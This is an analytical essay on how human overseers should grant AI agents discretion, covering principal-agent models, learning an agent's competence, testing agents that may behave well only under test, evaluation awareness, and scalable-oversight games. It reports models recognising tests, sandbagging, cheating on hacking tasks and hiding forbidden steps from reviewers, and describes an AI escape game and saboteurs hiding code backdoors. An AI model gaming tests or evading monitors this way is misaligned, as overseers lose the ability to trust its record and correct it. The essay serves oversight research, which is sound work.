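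Overseers often want a veto because the agent may not share their goals, but the game assumes that it does. Suppose π is 90 percent, an aligned agent's action gains 1 and a misaligned agent's action loses 9. Delegating without a veto then gains nothing on average. An overseer who rejects half of the harmful proposals and a tenth of the good ones raises the average to 0.36, while one who rejects half of all proposals at random leaves it at zero. Dessein's result is therefore a poor argument against keeping a veto over actions the overseer can judge for herself, but a good reason not to rely on one when she knows only what the agent has told her.

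### When a human in the loop makes decisions worse

A human who has useful knowledge can still make decisions worse if their preferences differ from the overseer's. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) reverses the usual roles. An algorithm makes a prediction that everyone can see, and the overseer either acts on it or passes the decision to a better-informed but biased human. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a system like this for reports of child maltreatment. An algorithm gives each report a risk score. Reports with the highest scores are automatically accepted for follow-up, and a social worker decides the rest.

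Xu proves that handing a decision to a human makes the overseer better off only if the human's knowledge could lead to either choice and the overseer would agree with both. Suppose a child protection agency wants an investigation whenever the chance of maltreatment is at least 30 percent, but a social worker who finds investigations burdensome starts one only at 50 percent. The algorithm puts the chance at 40 percent. If the social worker's knowledge will change this to either 20 or 60 percent, the agency should hand over the case, because it would agree with the social worker's choice at either figure. If her knowledge will change it only to 35 or 45 percent, the agency should keep the case, because she would never investigate and the agency always would.

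As in Anesi and Seidmann's model, more information can make a biased decision-maker less useful. Suppose the algorithm says 60 percent. A social worker who can only refine this to 55 or 65 percent will always investigate, as the agency wants. One who can refine it to 45 or 75 percent will drop the half of cases at 45 percent, which the agency would have investigated. If still better information moves the estimate to 20 or 100 percent, the two agree again.

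A rule requiring a human to make every final decision will therefore make some decisions worse, unless the human is perfectly aligned or has conclusive information. Xu treats the European Union's AI Act as such a rule because it requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. That seems too strong, since someone can oversee a system without deciding every case. Xu's proof also shows only that harmful cases exist, not how common they are. Xu mentions a study of antidepressant prescriptions in which clinicians helped by an algorithm did worse than machine-learning systems alone. A difference in preferences could explain this, but so could ordinary mistakes.

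### Approval without understanding

Many overseers of AI agents have the right to reject an action but not the time or knowledge to judge it. Aghion and Tirole distinguish *formal authority* (the right to decide) from *real authority* (effective control over the decision). Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but often little control over it, and top executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

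In their model, an overseer and an agent investigate a set of possible projects. The overseer has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability e. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, it recommends its own favourite, which is worth a fraction a of B to her on average. She approves it because picking another project blindly could be much worse. She has formal authority in both cases, but the agent has real authority in the second.

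Her expected benefit, before counting the effort of investigating, is EB + (1 − E)eaB. If she gives the agent formal authority, it picks its own favourite whenever it is informed, and she gets her way only when she is informed and it is not. For given values of E and e, the difference between the two arrangements is

E × e × (1 − a) × B.

Formal authority makes a difference only when the overseer and the agent are both informed and they disagree. Suppose the overseer's preferred project is worth B = 1 to her, the agent is informed with probability e = 0.8, and the two prefer the same project with probability a = 0.6. When they disagree, the agent's choice is worth nothing to her. An overseer who understands half of the projects then gains 0.16 on average by keeping formal authority. One who understands 5 percent of them gains 0.016, so requiring her approval is nearly the same as full delegation.

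Someone who oversees many agents can easily end up in the second position. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the reasons real authority shifts to subordinates. They see an advantage in this because subordinates then show more initiative, but as with Gailmard and Patty's argument about bureaucrats, little of this carries over to AI agents. If an overseer has an hour a day to review requests and each takes six minutes to understand, she can properly review ten. If the agents send 200 requests in a day and she approves them all, she has understood at most 5 percent of what she approved.

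The company's approval procedure determines what happens to the other 190. Mylovanov describes two procedures that the British Parliament uses for rules made by ministers. One requires Parliament to approve a rule explicitly, while the other makes the rule law unless Parliament rejects it within 40 days. An overseer who judges every request carefully would get the same result from both. If she runs out of time, she blocks the remaining requests under the first procedure, as long as she doesn't approve them unread, and allows them under the second.

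Rubber-stamping is reasonable in Aghion and Tirole's model because the agent's favourite project is always worth something to the overseer. If the agent may be misaligned or incompetent, the overseer should approve an unread request only if the chance of a good outcome is above the break-even probability, the same condition that applies to letting the agent act without asking. An overseer who wouldn't let an agent delete customer records unsupervised should therefore reject the deletion requests she has no time to read.

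## Learning how competent an agent is

To use the break-even probability, an overseer needs an estimate of how often the agent succeeds. She usually starts with a rough guess and revises it as results come in. Calculations in this section without a named source are illustrations, not published results.

### From a run of successes to a permission

Suppose an agent proposes deletions of old customer records, and the overseer checks each one and notes whether it was right. At first she considers every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities, after s successes and f failures she should put the chance that the next deletion is right at

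(s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

This is 50 percent before any results, 67 percent after one success and 90 percent after eight in a row. If a wrong deletion does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the break-even probability is 90 percent, and she needs nine successes in a row to pass it. If it does 99 times as much harm, the break-even probability is 99 percent, and she needs 99 successes in a row.

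| What the overseer requires | Successes needed, threshold 0.9 | Successes needed, threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate above the threshold, no failures | 9 | 99 |
| Estimate above the threshold, one failure | 18 | 198 |
| 95 percent sure the true rate is above the threshold, no failures | 28 | 298 |
| Estimate above the threshold, no failures, pessimistic start | 81 | 891 |

A single failure doubles the number of successes the overseer needs. The pessimistic overseer in the last row starts with an estimate of 10 percent, as if she had already seen eight failures. She needs nine times as many successes as the open-minded overseer. The third row suits an overseer for whom harm grows faster than the number of errors.

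The same track record can justify one permission and not another. She can let the agent act on records with backups before she has seen any results, because the break-even probability there is only 20 percent. After nine successes, she can also let it act on records that are hard to restore, and after 99, on records with no backup. In the server example, she can increase the agent's discretion more gradually. With a bias of 0.1 and an agent that knows no more about its competence than she does, the best cap rises from 65 servers to 85 after eight correct signals in a row.

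These numbers are valid only if each result is an independent sample of the work the agent will actually do. If nine copies of the agent delete the same record, their results provide little more evidence than one copy's would.

### Why underestimates last longer

An overseer who withholds discretion from an agent may never find out that she underestimated it, which is the abstention trap that Gans describes. Suppose she believes the agent is right 80 percent of the time when the true figure is 98 percent. If a right deletion gains 1 and a wrong one loses 9, as in the earlier example, she forgoes an average of 0.8 per task for as long as she holds this belief.

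Another overseer believes her agent is right 95 percent of the time, as firmly as if she had seen 18 successes and no failures, but it is actually right 80 percent of the time. She lets it act and loses an average of 1 per task. About one deletion in five goes wrong, so after ten or so tasks her estimate typically falls below 90 percent and she stops. The first overseer forgoes as much as she lost in 13 tasks, and continues to forgo more after that.

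An overseer who overestimates an agent's competence can learn this from its failures only if she notices them and can recover from them. An agent that is right 99 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure. If she sees such a run and then gives the agent access to records with no backup, the first failure she sees may destroy some of them permanently.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, models an estimate that moves toward the agent's true success rate as results arrive and slides back toward the overseer's starting guess as old results go out of date. It settles at

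(η × true rate + δ × starting guess)/(η + δ),

where η is how fast new results arrive and δ is how fast old ones lose their relevance. Take an agent that is right 98 percent of the time and a starting guess of 50 percent. If results arrive 20 times as fast as they go out of date, the estimate settles at 96 percent. At five times as fast, it settles at 90 percent, and at equal speed at 74 percent. With no new results it stays at 50 percent, however good the agent is.

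The overseer can often learn how competent an agent is without granting it discretion. She can run it on past cases whose answers she knows, or have it propose actions while a person does the job and then compare its proposals with what the person did. Both methods take effort, and neither helps with tasks where she can't tell which answer was right.

### When authority should rise with evidence

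Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, studies an organisation that revises its beliefs and an AI system's authority as evidence arrives. At each step, the organisation blends the system's recommendation with that of a process it already trusts, giving the system's recommendation a weight of α. If the system recommends putting 80 percent of a fund into shares and the trusted process recommends 40 percent, an α of 0.25 means putting 50 percent into shares.

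Dixon proves that an agent's authority, α, should rise, or at least not fall, when better evidence makes more authority more valuable compared with less. This follows almost directly from the assumption, but it does rule out giving an agent more authority only because the estimate of its competence has become more certain. A hundred more results showing that an agent is right 70 percent of the time would make an overseer surer of her estimate, but they would give her no reason to let the agent delete records.

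Authority should also shrink as risk grows. Dixon's measure of risk increases with how uncertain the organisation's beliefs are, how sharply they have just changed, and how large the organisation expects losses to be. The rule holds only if greater risk doesn't make delegation more useful for the future. That condition can fail because delegating produces information, which is often most useful to an overseer who is very unsure. The rule therefore suits high-stakes permissions better than small, reversible trials.

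A third result is that an AI system's authority shouldn't change if only its stated confidence changes, while the evidence, its recommendation and its record stay the same. Stated confidence still counts as evidence if it has predicted success in the past.

Dixon tested an adaptive policy of this kind on simulated financial markets, with 500 runs for each type of AI system. The table shows average annual growth.

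| AI system | Trusted process alone | AI system alone | Adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Good at first, then failing | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy prevented most of the damage from bad systems but captured only about a third of the possible gain from a perfect one. Dixon also compared it with five simpler rules, and it scored best in three of four settings. However, the score measured the same kind of objective the policy was designed to maximise. When Dixon ranked the rules by risk-adjusted investment return, the policy only tied with a rule that relied on the AI system's stated confidence.

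### Judging work before anyone corrects it

If a reviewer corrects the agent's work, the quality of the final product says little about the agent. Azevedo calls this *masking*. If the agent is right with probability r and the reviewer fixes a share c of its errors, the final product is right with probability

r + (1 − r)c.

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right two thirds of the time and the reviewer fixes 70 percent of its errors, so 90 percent of the final work is right. Someone who judged the agent by the final work would overestimate its competence by 35 percent.

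At the same stakes as before, the work breaks even with the reviewer but loses an average of 2.3 per task without one. An overseer who sees the 90 percent might still conclude that the reviewer is no longer needed. In Azevedo's simulations, a policy based only on corrected work gave agents 36 percent too much authority.

The problem grows when agents pass work along a chain. In simulated chains of five agents with a reviewer after each, the first agent looked 1.77 times as competent as it was and the last looked 2.20 times as competent. Mistakes that get past one reviewer make the next agent's job harder, so the next reviewer has more errors to hide.

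The remedy is to keep the agent's drafts and score them separately from the final work. Counting the reviewer's corrections isn't enough. In the example, the agent makes about 33 errors in 100 tasks, and the reviewer finds 23 of them. An overseer who counts only those 23 would think the agent is right 77 percent of the time, when the true figure is 67 percent. To find the other ten, someone has to examine a sample of drafts more carefully than the usual review does.

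Once the overseer knows how good the agent's drafts are, she can work out how much review to drop. Suppose she wants 80 percent of the final work to be right, and the reviewer fixes 65 percent of the errors in the work they read. The reviewer must then read about 85 percent of the work if the agent is right 55 percent of the time, but only about 31 percent if it is right 75 percent of the time, according to Azevedo's formula.

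Azevedo tested the theory mainly on simulations built from the theory's assumptions, with agents that don't adapt to the reviewer. The figures may not hold in other settings, but the case for scoring drafts separately doesn't depend on them.

### How reliance can erode the overseer's own skill

An overseer who delegates more work gets less practice. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person whose skill grows when they do tasks themselves and fades when they delegate. The person delegates more when the AI system does better than they do and less when it does worse.

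If a person always delegates the same share of tasks, their skill settles at a single level. In the paper's default setting, that level is 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1 for someone who delegates 30 percent of tasks, and 0.82 for someone who delegates 10 percent.

When the share of tasks a person delegates responds to results, the person ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or without skill and delegating everything. Small differences at the start can decide which. Suppose the person and the AI system both have a skill of 0.5. By the paper's formula, the person eventually regains full skill if they start by delegating less than a third of the tasks, and loses all skill if they start above a third. If both have a skill of 0.8, the threshold is only 11 percent. A better AI system makes losing skill more likely, and so does overestimating the system.

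The person may not notice the loss for a long time because delegating to a better system improves results at first. Huang and Vishnoi prove that results eventually become worse than they would have been without AI, but their proof assumes that a person who keeps practising approaches perfection and therefore overtakes any imperfect AI system. Where that assumption is unrealistic, getting worse at doing the task alone may matter less to an overseer than losing the ability to check the system's work.

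That loss would also distort her evidence about the agent. Suppose she reviews the work herself and the share of errors she catches falls from 70 to 35 percent. In the earlier example, she would find about 12 errors in 100 tasks instead of 23. The agent's success rate would appear to have risen from 77 to 88 percent, although only her ability to catch errors had changed.

Huang and Vishnoi suggest reducing reliance on an AI system quickly when it does badly, and counting people's lost practice as a drawback of delegating. Their model's results for fixed delegation also support reserving a set share of tasks for people. The model is meant to show possible patterns, and nobody has fitted it to data on real overseers.

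### Testing an agent that wants to pass

A strategic agent may choose its results, so they may not reflect what it can do and tends to do, as we have assumed so far. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies an overseer who can test an agent before deploying it but can't restrict what it does afterwards.

The agent is aligned with probability π. Once deployed, it takes either a good action, which gives the overseer a payoff of G, or a bad one, which gives her −1. An aligned agent wants to take the good action. A misaligned agent gets R from the bad action, −1 from the good action, and 0 if the overseer never deploys it.

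If the agent can tell a test from the real task, both types behave well in the test, and the misaligned type takes the bad action once deployed. Passing therefore gives the overseer no evidence about which type the agent is, so if π was 50 percent before a thousand such tests, it is still 50 percent afterwards.

Chen and colleagues suppose instead that the overseer makes the tests look identical to the real task and erases the agent's memory after each one. With an AI system, she can erase the memory by running a fresh copy each time. The agent knows how the procedure works but can't tell which test it is in, or whether it is doing the real task, so it has to behave the same way, or randomise with the same odds, every time.

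Suppose the overseer deploys the agent only if it behaves well in all N tests. A misaligned agent that always behaves badly never gets deployed. If it always behaves well, it gets deployed but then takes the good action, which it likes less than not being deployed. Its best choice is to behave well with probability

N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

The table, calculated from this formula, shows how likely such an agent is to pass.

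| Number of tests | Good behaviour in each test, R = 1 | Chance of passing all, R = 1 | Good behaviour in each test, R = 9 | Chance of passing all, R = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% | 75% | 24% |
| 20 | 48% | under 0.01% | 86% | 4.6% |
| 50 | 49% | under 0.01% | 88% | 0.2% |

With more tests, the agent behaves better in each one but is less likely to pass them all. If π was 50 percent and R is 9, an agent that passes 20 tests has about a 96 percent chance of being aligned. Chen and colleagues call this the *screening effect*.

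Testing also has a *disciplining effect*, because a misaligned agent that passes will still sometimes behave well when deployed. The overseer may prefer discipline to screening. Suppose G is 1 and R is 9. If she runs many tests and sets the pass mark just below 90 percent, a misaligned agent will behave well slightly more often than the pass mark requires. She then deploys nearly every agent, and a misaligned one is worth about 0.8 to her. With π at 50 percent, her average gain is about 0.9, compared with 0.5 if she could identify and reject every misaligned agent. If a bad action instead loses nine times what a good one gains, an agent that behaves well 90 percent of the time is worth nothing to her, and she should use the tests only for screening.

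#### What the overseer must commit to

The overseer wants to deploy the agent after enough perfect results but not after a bad one, so the agent has reason to believe she will follow the screening rule even if she hasn't bound herself to it in advance.

To get the full benefit of discipline, the principal must commit to making deployment depend on the agent's results. Once she knows that even a misaligned agent will behave well often enough to be worth using, she is tempted to deploy it whatever its results. If the agent expects this, it has no reason to behave well. Without the commitment, she can't do better on average than perfect screening, which is worth πG.

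She could also randomise the number of tests, so that even an agent that remembers everything can't be sure whether it is being tested. Suppose she draws a number from 0 to 99 at random and deploys the agent if it passes that many tests. A misaligned agent does best to misbehave at the first opportunity, and she catches it unless she drew 0, which happens one time in a hundred. But when she draws 0, she has to deploy the agent without having learned anything new about it. Chen and colleagues prove that if she wouldn't do this, the tests are worthless.

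#### When the disguise is imperfect

Screening can still work if the agent gets clues about whether a task is real, as long as every clue that appears in deployment also appears in some tests. Suppose only one test in a hundred looks real. A misaligned agent can behave perfectly in the other 99, but it still has to decide what to do when a task looks real. The overseer then needs roughly 2,000 tests to learn as much as she would from 20 that all looked real.

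The scheme works only for tasks that she can imitate convincingly and score reliably, and the tests must have no real consequences. Proving a mathematical conjecture may qualify, since she can check the proof, but running a company for a year probably doesn't. Chen and colleagues also note that running an AI system repeatedly with altered memories may be unethical if such systems have welfare.

### Whether current models recognise tests

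Many models can tell tests from real use at least some of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a simple classifier and found that internal activity differed between tests and real use in all six models it studied. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that, within months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as US models.

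Reading what a model writes isn't a reliable way to find out whether it has identified a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, the older version identified tests 12.5 percent of the time and the newer one 45.5 percent, but unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent of cases.

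Agents that recognise a test don't always behave differently, and when they do, they sometimes behave worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and misinforming it about the test's purpose made them worse. A safety test can therefore make an agent look worse than it is when the agent misunderstands what the test is for.

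Evaluators sometimes can't tell how far to trust a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little idea of the effect's size or direction.

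#### Underperforming and cheating

A model that deliberately does badly would make an overseer underestimate it. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found that models can do this when prompted but had seen no evidence of them doing it spontaneously. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a similar point about earlier experiments, including one in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model then did worse, but the researchers had given it both the goal and the reason to do badly.

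Psychologists can detect faked memory loss by looking for scores below chance. Someone guessing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right, so someone who gets only five right must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. This test may not work for AI models. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, which need not push a score below chance.

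Cheating can make a model look more competent than it is. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models AISI tested on hacking tasks cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. An overseer should therefore check how an agent passed a test before counting the pass as a success.

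### New versions and harder tasks

Suppose the record-deleting agent has 98 successes and no failures when its developer replaces it with a new version. One simple approach is to count each old result as a fraction of a new one. If the overseer counts each as a quarter, the old record counts as 24.5 successes, and her estimate for the new version is 96 percent. That is high enough if the break-even probability is 90 percent, but if it is 99 percent, she needs at least 74 more successes without a failure. She can choose the fraction by checking how well the results of earlier versions predicted those of their successors.

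A discount of this kind reduces the weight of every old result equally, but a new version may change some behaviours much more than others. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which a line added to a task said that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.1's rate of cheating barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34 to 7 percent. An overseer who had found that such cues made little difference to the old version would have been wrong to expect the same of the new one. Rerunning the old tasks on a new version takes little effort, but the overseer also has to check that the tests still measure the same thing.

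Success on easy tasks is weak evidence that an agent can do hard ones. Suppose a good agent always succeeds at an easy task and a poor one succeeds 99 percent of the time. Then 98 successes in a row multiply the odds that the agent is the good one by only 2.7. If the good agent succeeds at a hard task 95 percent of the time and the poor one 60 percent, five successes in a row multiply those odds by ten. An overseer who wants to extend an agent's discretion learns more from a few supervised attempts at the harder work than from another hundred easy successes.

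Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it completes a ten-step task 90 percent of the time and a 50-step task only 61 percent of the time. Agents that notice and fix their own errors will do better, but the overseer needs results from long tasks to know how much better.

Evidence of alignment carries over even less reliably when the stakes rise. An agent with a conflicting goal may have nothing to gain from misbehaving while it edits help pages, but much to gain once it controls payments. In that case, it and an aligned agent would both have clean records on the help pages, so a clean record there should barely change the overseer's estimate of π for the payment system.

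## Overseeing agents more capable than the overseer

An overseer may give an agent work that she couldn't do herself, and sometimes she can't tell whether the result is right. In those cases she learns little from the agent's record, because she doesn't know which results to count as successes. How much discretion she should give depends on both the agent's competence and how much of the work she can check. Calculations in this section without a named source are illustrations, not published results.

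### Checking can be easier than doing

An overseer doesn't have to be as capable as the agent to check its work. Someone who could never have found a bug can still check the fix by running the test that used to fail, and a computer can verify each step of a proof that nobody in the company could have written. Other work is about as hard to check as it is to do. If an agent recommends a five-year plan for rebuilding the payment system, the overseer may have to wait five years to see how it turns out, and even then she won't know whether another plan would have been better.

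Suppose she reviews each action before it takes effect, and her review stops a share c of the wrong actions and none of the right ones. If the agent is right with probability p, delegating with review is worth

pG − (1 − p)(1 − c)H.

The break-even probability falls from H/(G + H) to (1 − c)H/(G + (1 − c)H). The table shows this probability for G = 1, excluding review time.

| Share of errors caught | Accuracy the agent needs, H = 9 | Accuracy the agent needs, H = 99 |
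|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 82% | 98% |
| 90% | 47% | 91% |
| 99% | 8% | 50% |

A review that catches half of an agent's errors hardly lowers the level of competence the agent needs, but one that catches nearly all of them can make a poor agent usable. For example, an agent that is usually wrong could still help find proofs if a computer rejects the bad ones.

The share of an agent's errors that the overseer catches may fall as the agent improves, because the remaining errors are harder to spot. Suppose an old version is right 80 percent of the time and the overseer catches 76 percent of its errors. A new version is right 95 percent of the time, but the overseer catches only 24 percent of its errors. In 100 tasks, the errors caught fall from about 15 to 1, while the errors missed fall only from 4.8 to 3.8.

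### Helping a weaker judge

Most research on scalable oversight aims to help a weaker judge catch a larger share of errors. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a side. Each system is trying to win and is capable enough to find the flaw in a false argument by the other, so the judge doesn't have to find it unaided. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the aim as surfacing information that the judge might otherwise miss. Debate can fail if the flaw lies deep in an argument too long for anyone to work through, or if the two systems cooperate to deceive the judge.

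AI-assisted review is simpler. An AI system answers the overseer's questions about a piece of work or criticises it, and she decides whether the criticism is sound. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gave people an unreliable AI assistant to chat with while they worked on difficult tasks. They did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did without it. This is encouraging for assistants that make honest mistakes, but people would find it harder to benefit from an assistant that tried to mislead them.

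*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes another method, in which researchers train a strong model on answers labelled by a weaker one and test whether it ends up better than its supervisor. They hope the strong model will learn what the supervisor meant to teach without copying the supervisor's mistakes. Even if this works, the overseer has no better way to check the model, because she still can't tell which of its disagreements with her are improvements.

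*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* instead makes the agent more cautious. It combines methods for discouraging disruptive actions with a statistical technique that sets a threshold from past cases, giving the overseer a formal guarantee. Such guarantees usually require new cases to resemble the old ones, which is least certain when the agent is doing something new.

### How oversight fares as the gap grows

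In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes as the agent becomes more capable than its overseer. Language models played games in which one model tried to defeat oversight and another tried to prevent this. The measure of general ability was each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent is ten times as likely to win as to lose. The researchers then gave each model separate ratings for how well it played each side of each game.

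In the game Mafia, one player secretly eliminates the others, who try to identify the culprit. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue over three rounds and picks an answer. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program that must still pass its normal tests, and another model inspects the code. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays the company's monitor, and a third decides what happens.

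They used the results to study *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. The table gives their estimates for a final agent 400 points above the first overseer, using the best number of stages.

| Game | Side that gains more from extra ability | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
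| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Agent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

The success rates generally fall further as the gap grows. Debate's 51.7 percent at this gap is much higher than the other rates but barely better than chance, since a judge who picked at random would be right half the time. Debate is still promising because more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge, so improving the judge would be worthwhile.

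In Backdoor Code, by contrast, extra ability helped the saboteur more than the inspector. Stronger saboteurs won more often because more of their sabotaged programs worked, though they were no better at hiding the flaws. Ordinary coding skill was enough to make them more dangerous.

These percentages are weak evidence about any particular agent today. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and they misbehaved because researchers told them to. Engels and colleagues note that a human would often find the backdoors obvious and that playing an escaping AI is very different from escaping. Their general finding, that oversight gets harder as the capability gap grows and at a rate that depends on the task, is more likely to remain true.

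#### Why more stages can help

Suppose the overseer's side would win 91 percent of the time against an equally capable agent, a 400-point advantage. If extra ability helps both sides equally, she has only a 9 percent chance of successfully overseeing an agent 800 points above her. Splitting the gap into four stages of 200 points gives each stage a 76 percent chance of success, and all four a 33 percent chance. With ten stages, the overall chance falls to 23 percent because there are more opportunities to fail.

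Nested oversight therefore helps only when the task favours the overseer. When it favours the agent, Engels and colleagues found that a single stage seems best. A failure at an intermediate stage is also worse than the formula implies, because a misaligned model is then trusted to oversee every later stage.

### Misjudging the gap

An overseer who underestimates an agent's ability also overestimates how well she can check its work. Suppose she is 80 percent sure that an agent is aligned. An aligned agent's change to the code gains 1, while a misaligned agent's change contains a hidden flaw and loses 9 unless she catches it. As before, she has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable agent, and the Elo formula gives her chance of catching the flaw.

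| Agent's lead over the overseer | Chance she catches the flaw | Value of delegating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 0.64 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.37 |
| 400 | 50% | −0.10 |
| 600 | 24% | −0.57 |
| 800 | 9% | −0.84 |

The overseer should delegate only if the agent's lead over her is below about 360 points. If she thinks the lead is 200 when it is 600, she delegates expecting to gain 0.37 and instead loses 0.57. If she thinks it is 600 when it is 200, she refuses to delegate and forgoes a gain of 0.37. Underestimating the agent's ability to get past her leads her to give it too much discretion, as does underestimating its capacity for harm.

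If an overseer's skill fades because she delegates so much, the agent's lead over her grows even when the agent stays the same. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are also becoming harder to oversee.

An overseer can estimate what share of flaws her review catches without measuring how much more capable the agent is, which is hard to do directly. If a colleague hides 50 known flaws in the agent's work and she finds 38, she catches about 76 percent of flaws of that kind. The agent may be capable of subtler flaws, so she should treat 76 percent as an upper limit.

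### AI research as a test case

AI companies already have to decide how much research to hand over to systems that may soon be better at it than they are. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes tracking how much of this research AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

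IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. No type of work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks. Claude studied how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

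The 26 percent figure measures how much discretion Claude has, not how much it should have. The increase since February could reflect greater competence, greater trust or both. Anthropic also used the kind of system it was measuring to do the ratings, so someone outside the company would want people to check a sample.

In August, a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by AI agents. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those go to people. That is about one transcript for every four million decisions. People can't supervise at this scale by reading, so their control depends almost entirely on how well the automated systems choose those 50. An overseer in this position should spend much of her effort testing the monitors, for example by planting misbehaviour to see whether they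 catch it.

#### Work that a benchmark can check

Some research is easy to score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), for example, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten known problems in small AI models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt and checked its scores on three to five benchmarks.

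Chen and colleagues designed the scoring to be hard to cheat. The agents never saw the test questions. A method scored zero overall if even one benchmark showed no improvement, and a method that made the model noticeably less capable didn't count. The researchers also kept one benchmark secret for each problem. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark for all ten problems, and the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked toward only a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. An overseer who can check work in only one way may get an agent that is good at passing that check.

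The agents' best methods also beat experienced safety researchers' best ideas on all seven problems where the researchers proposed any. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

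The experiment seems to support letting the agents choose what to try without asking, within an isolated environment. Human guidance about where to start didn't improve their results. But nothing in the experiment supports letting them pick the benchmarks or release the trained models. Of 1,601 runs, Chen and colleagues caught and excluded 2.4 percent for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. Other cheating may have escaped notice, especially since the reviewer that approved the agents' code ran on the same model and may have had the same blind spots.

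#### Work that only judgement can check

Much of alignment research has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that using AI agents to automate this part could fail even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. Their work could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident that their next system was aligned when it wasn't. If the agents failed to find a solution, the developers would at least know they didn't have one.

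AI systems may not yet be able to judge such work for an overseer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals and discussed their disagreements, and the models had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5, the best model, was right 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even the best model's score may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

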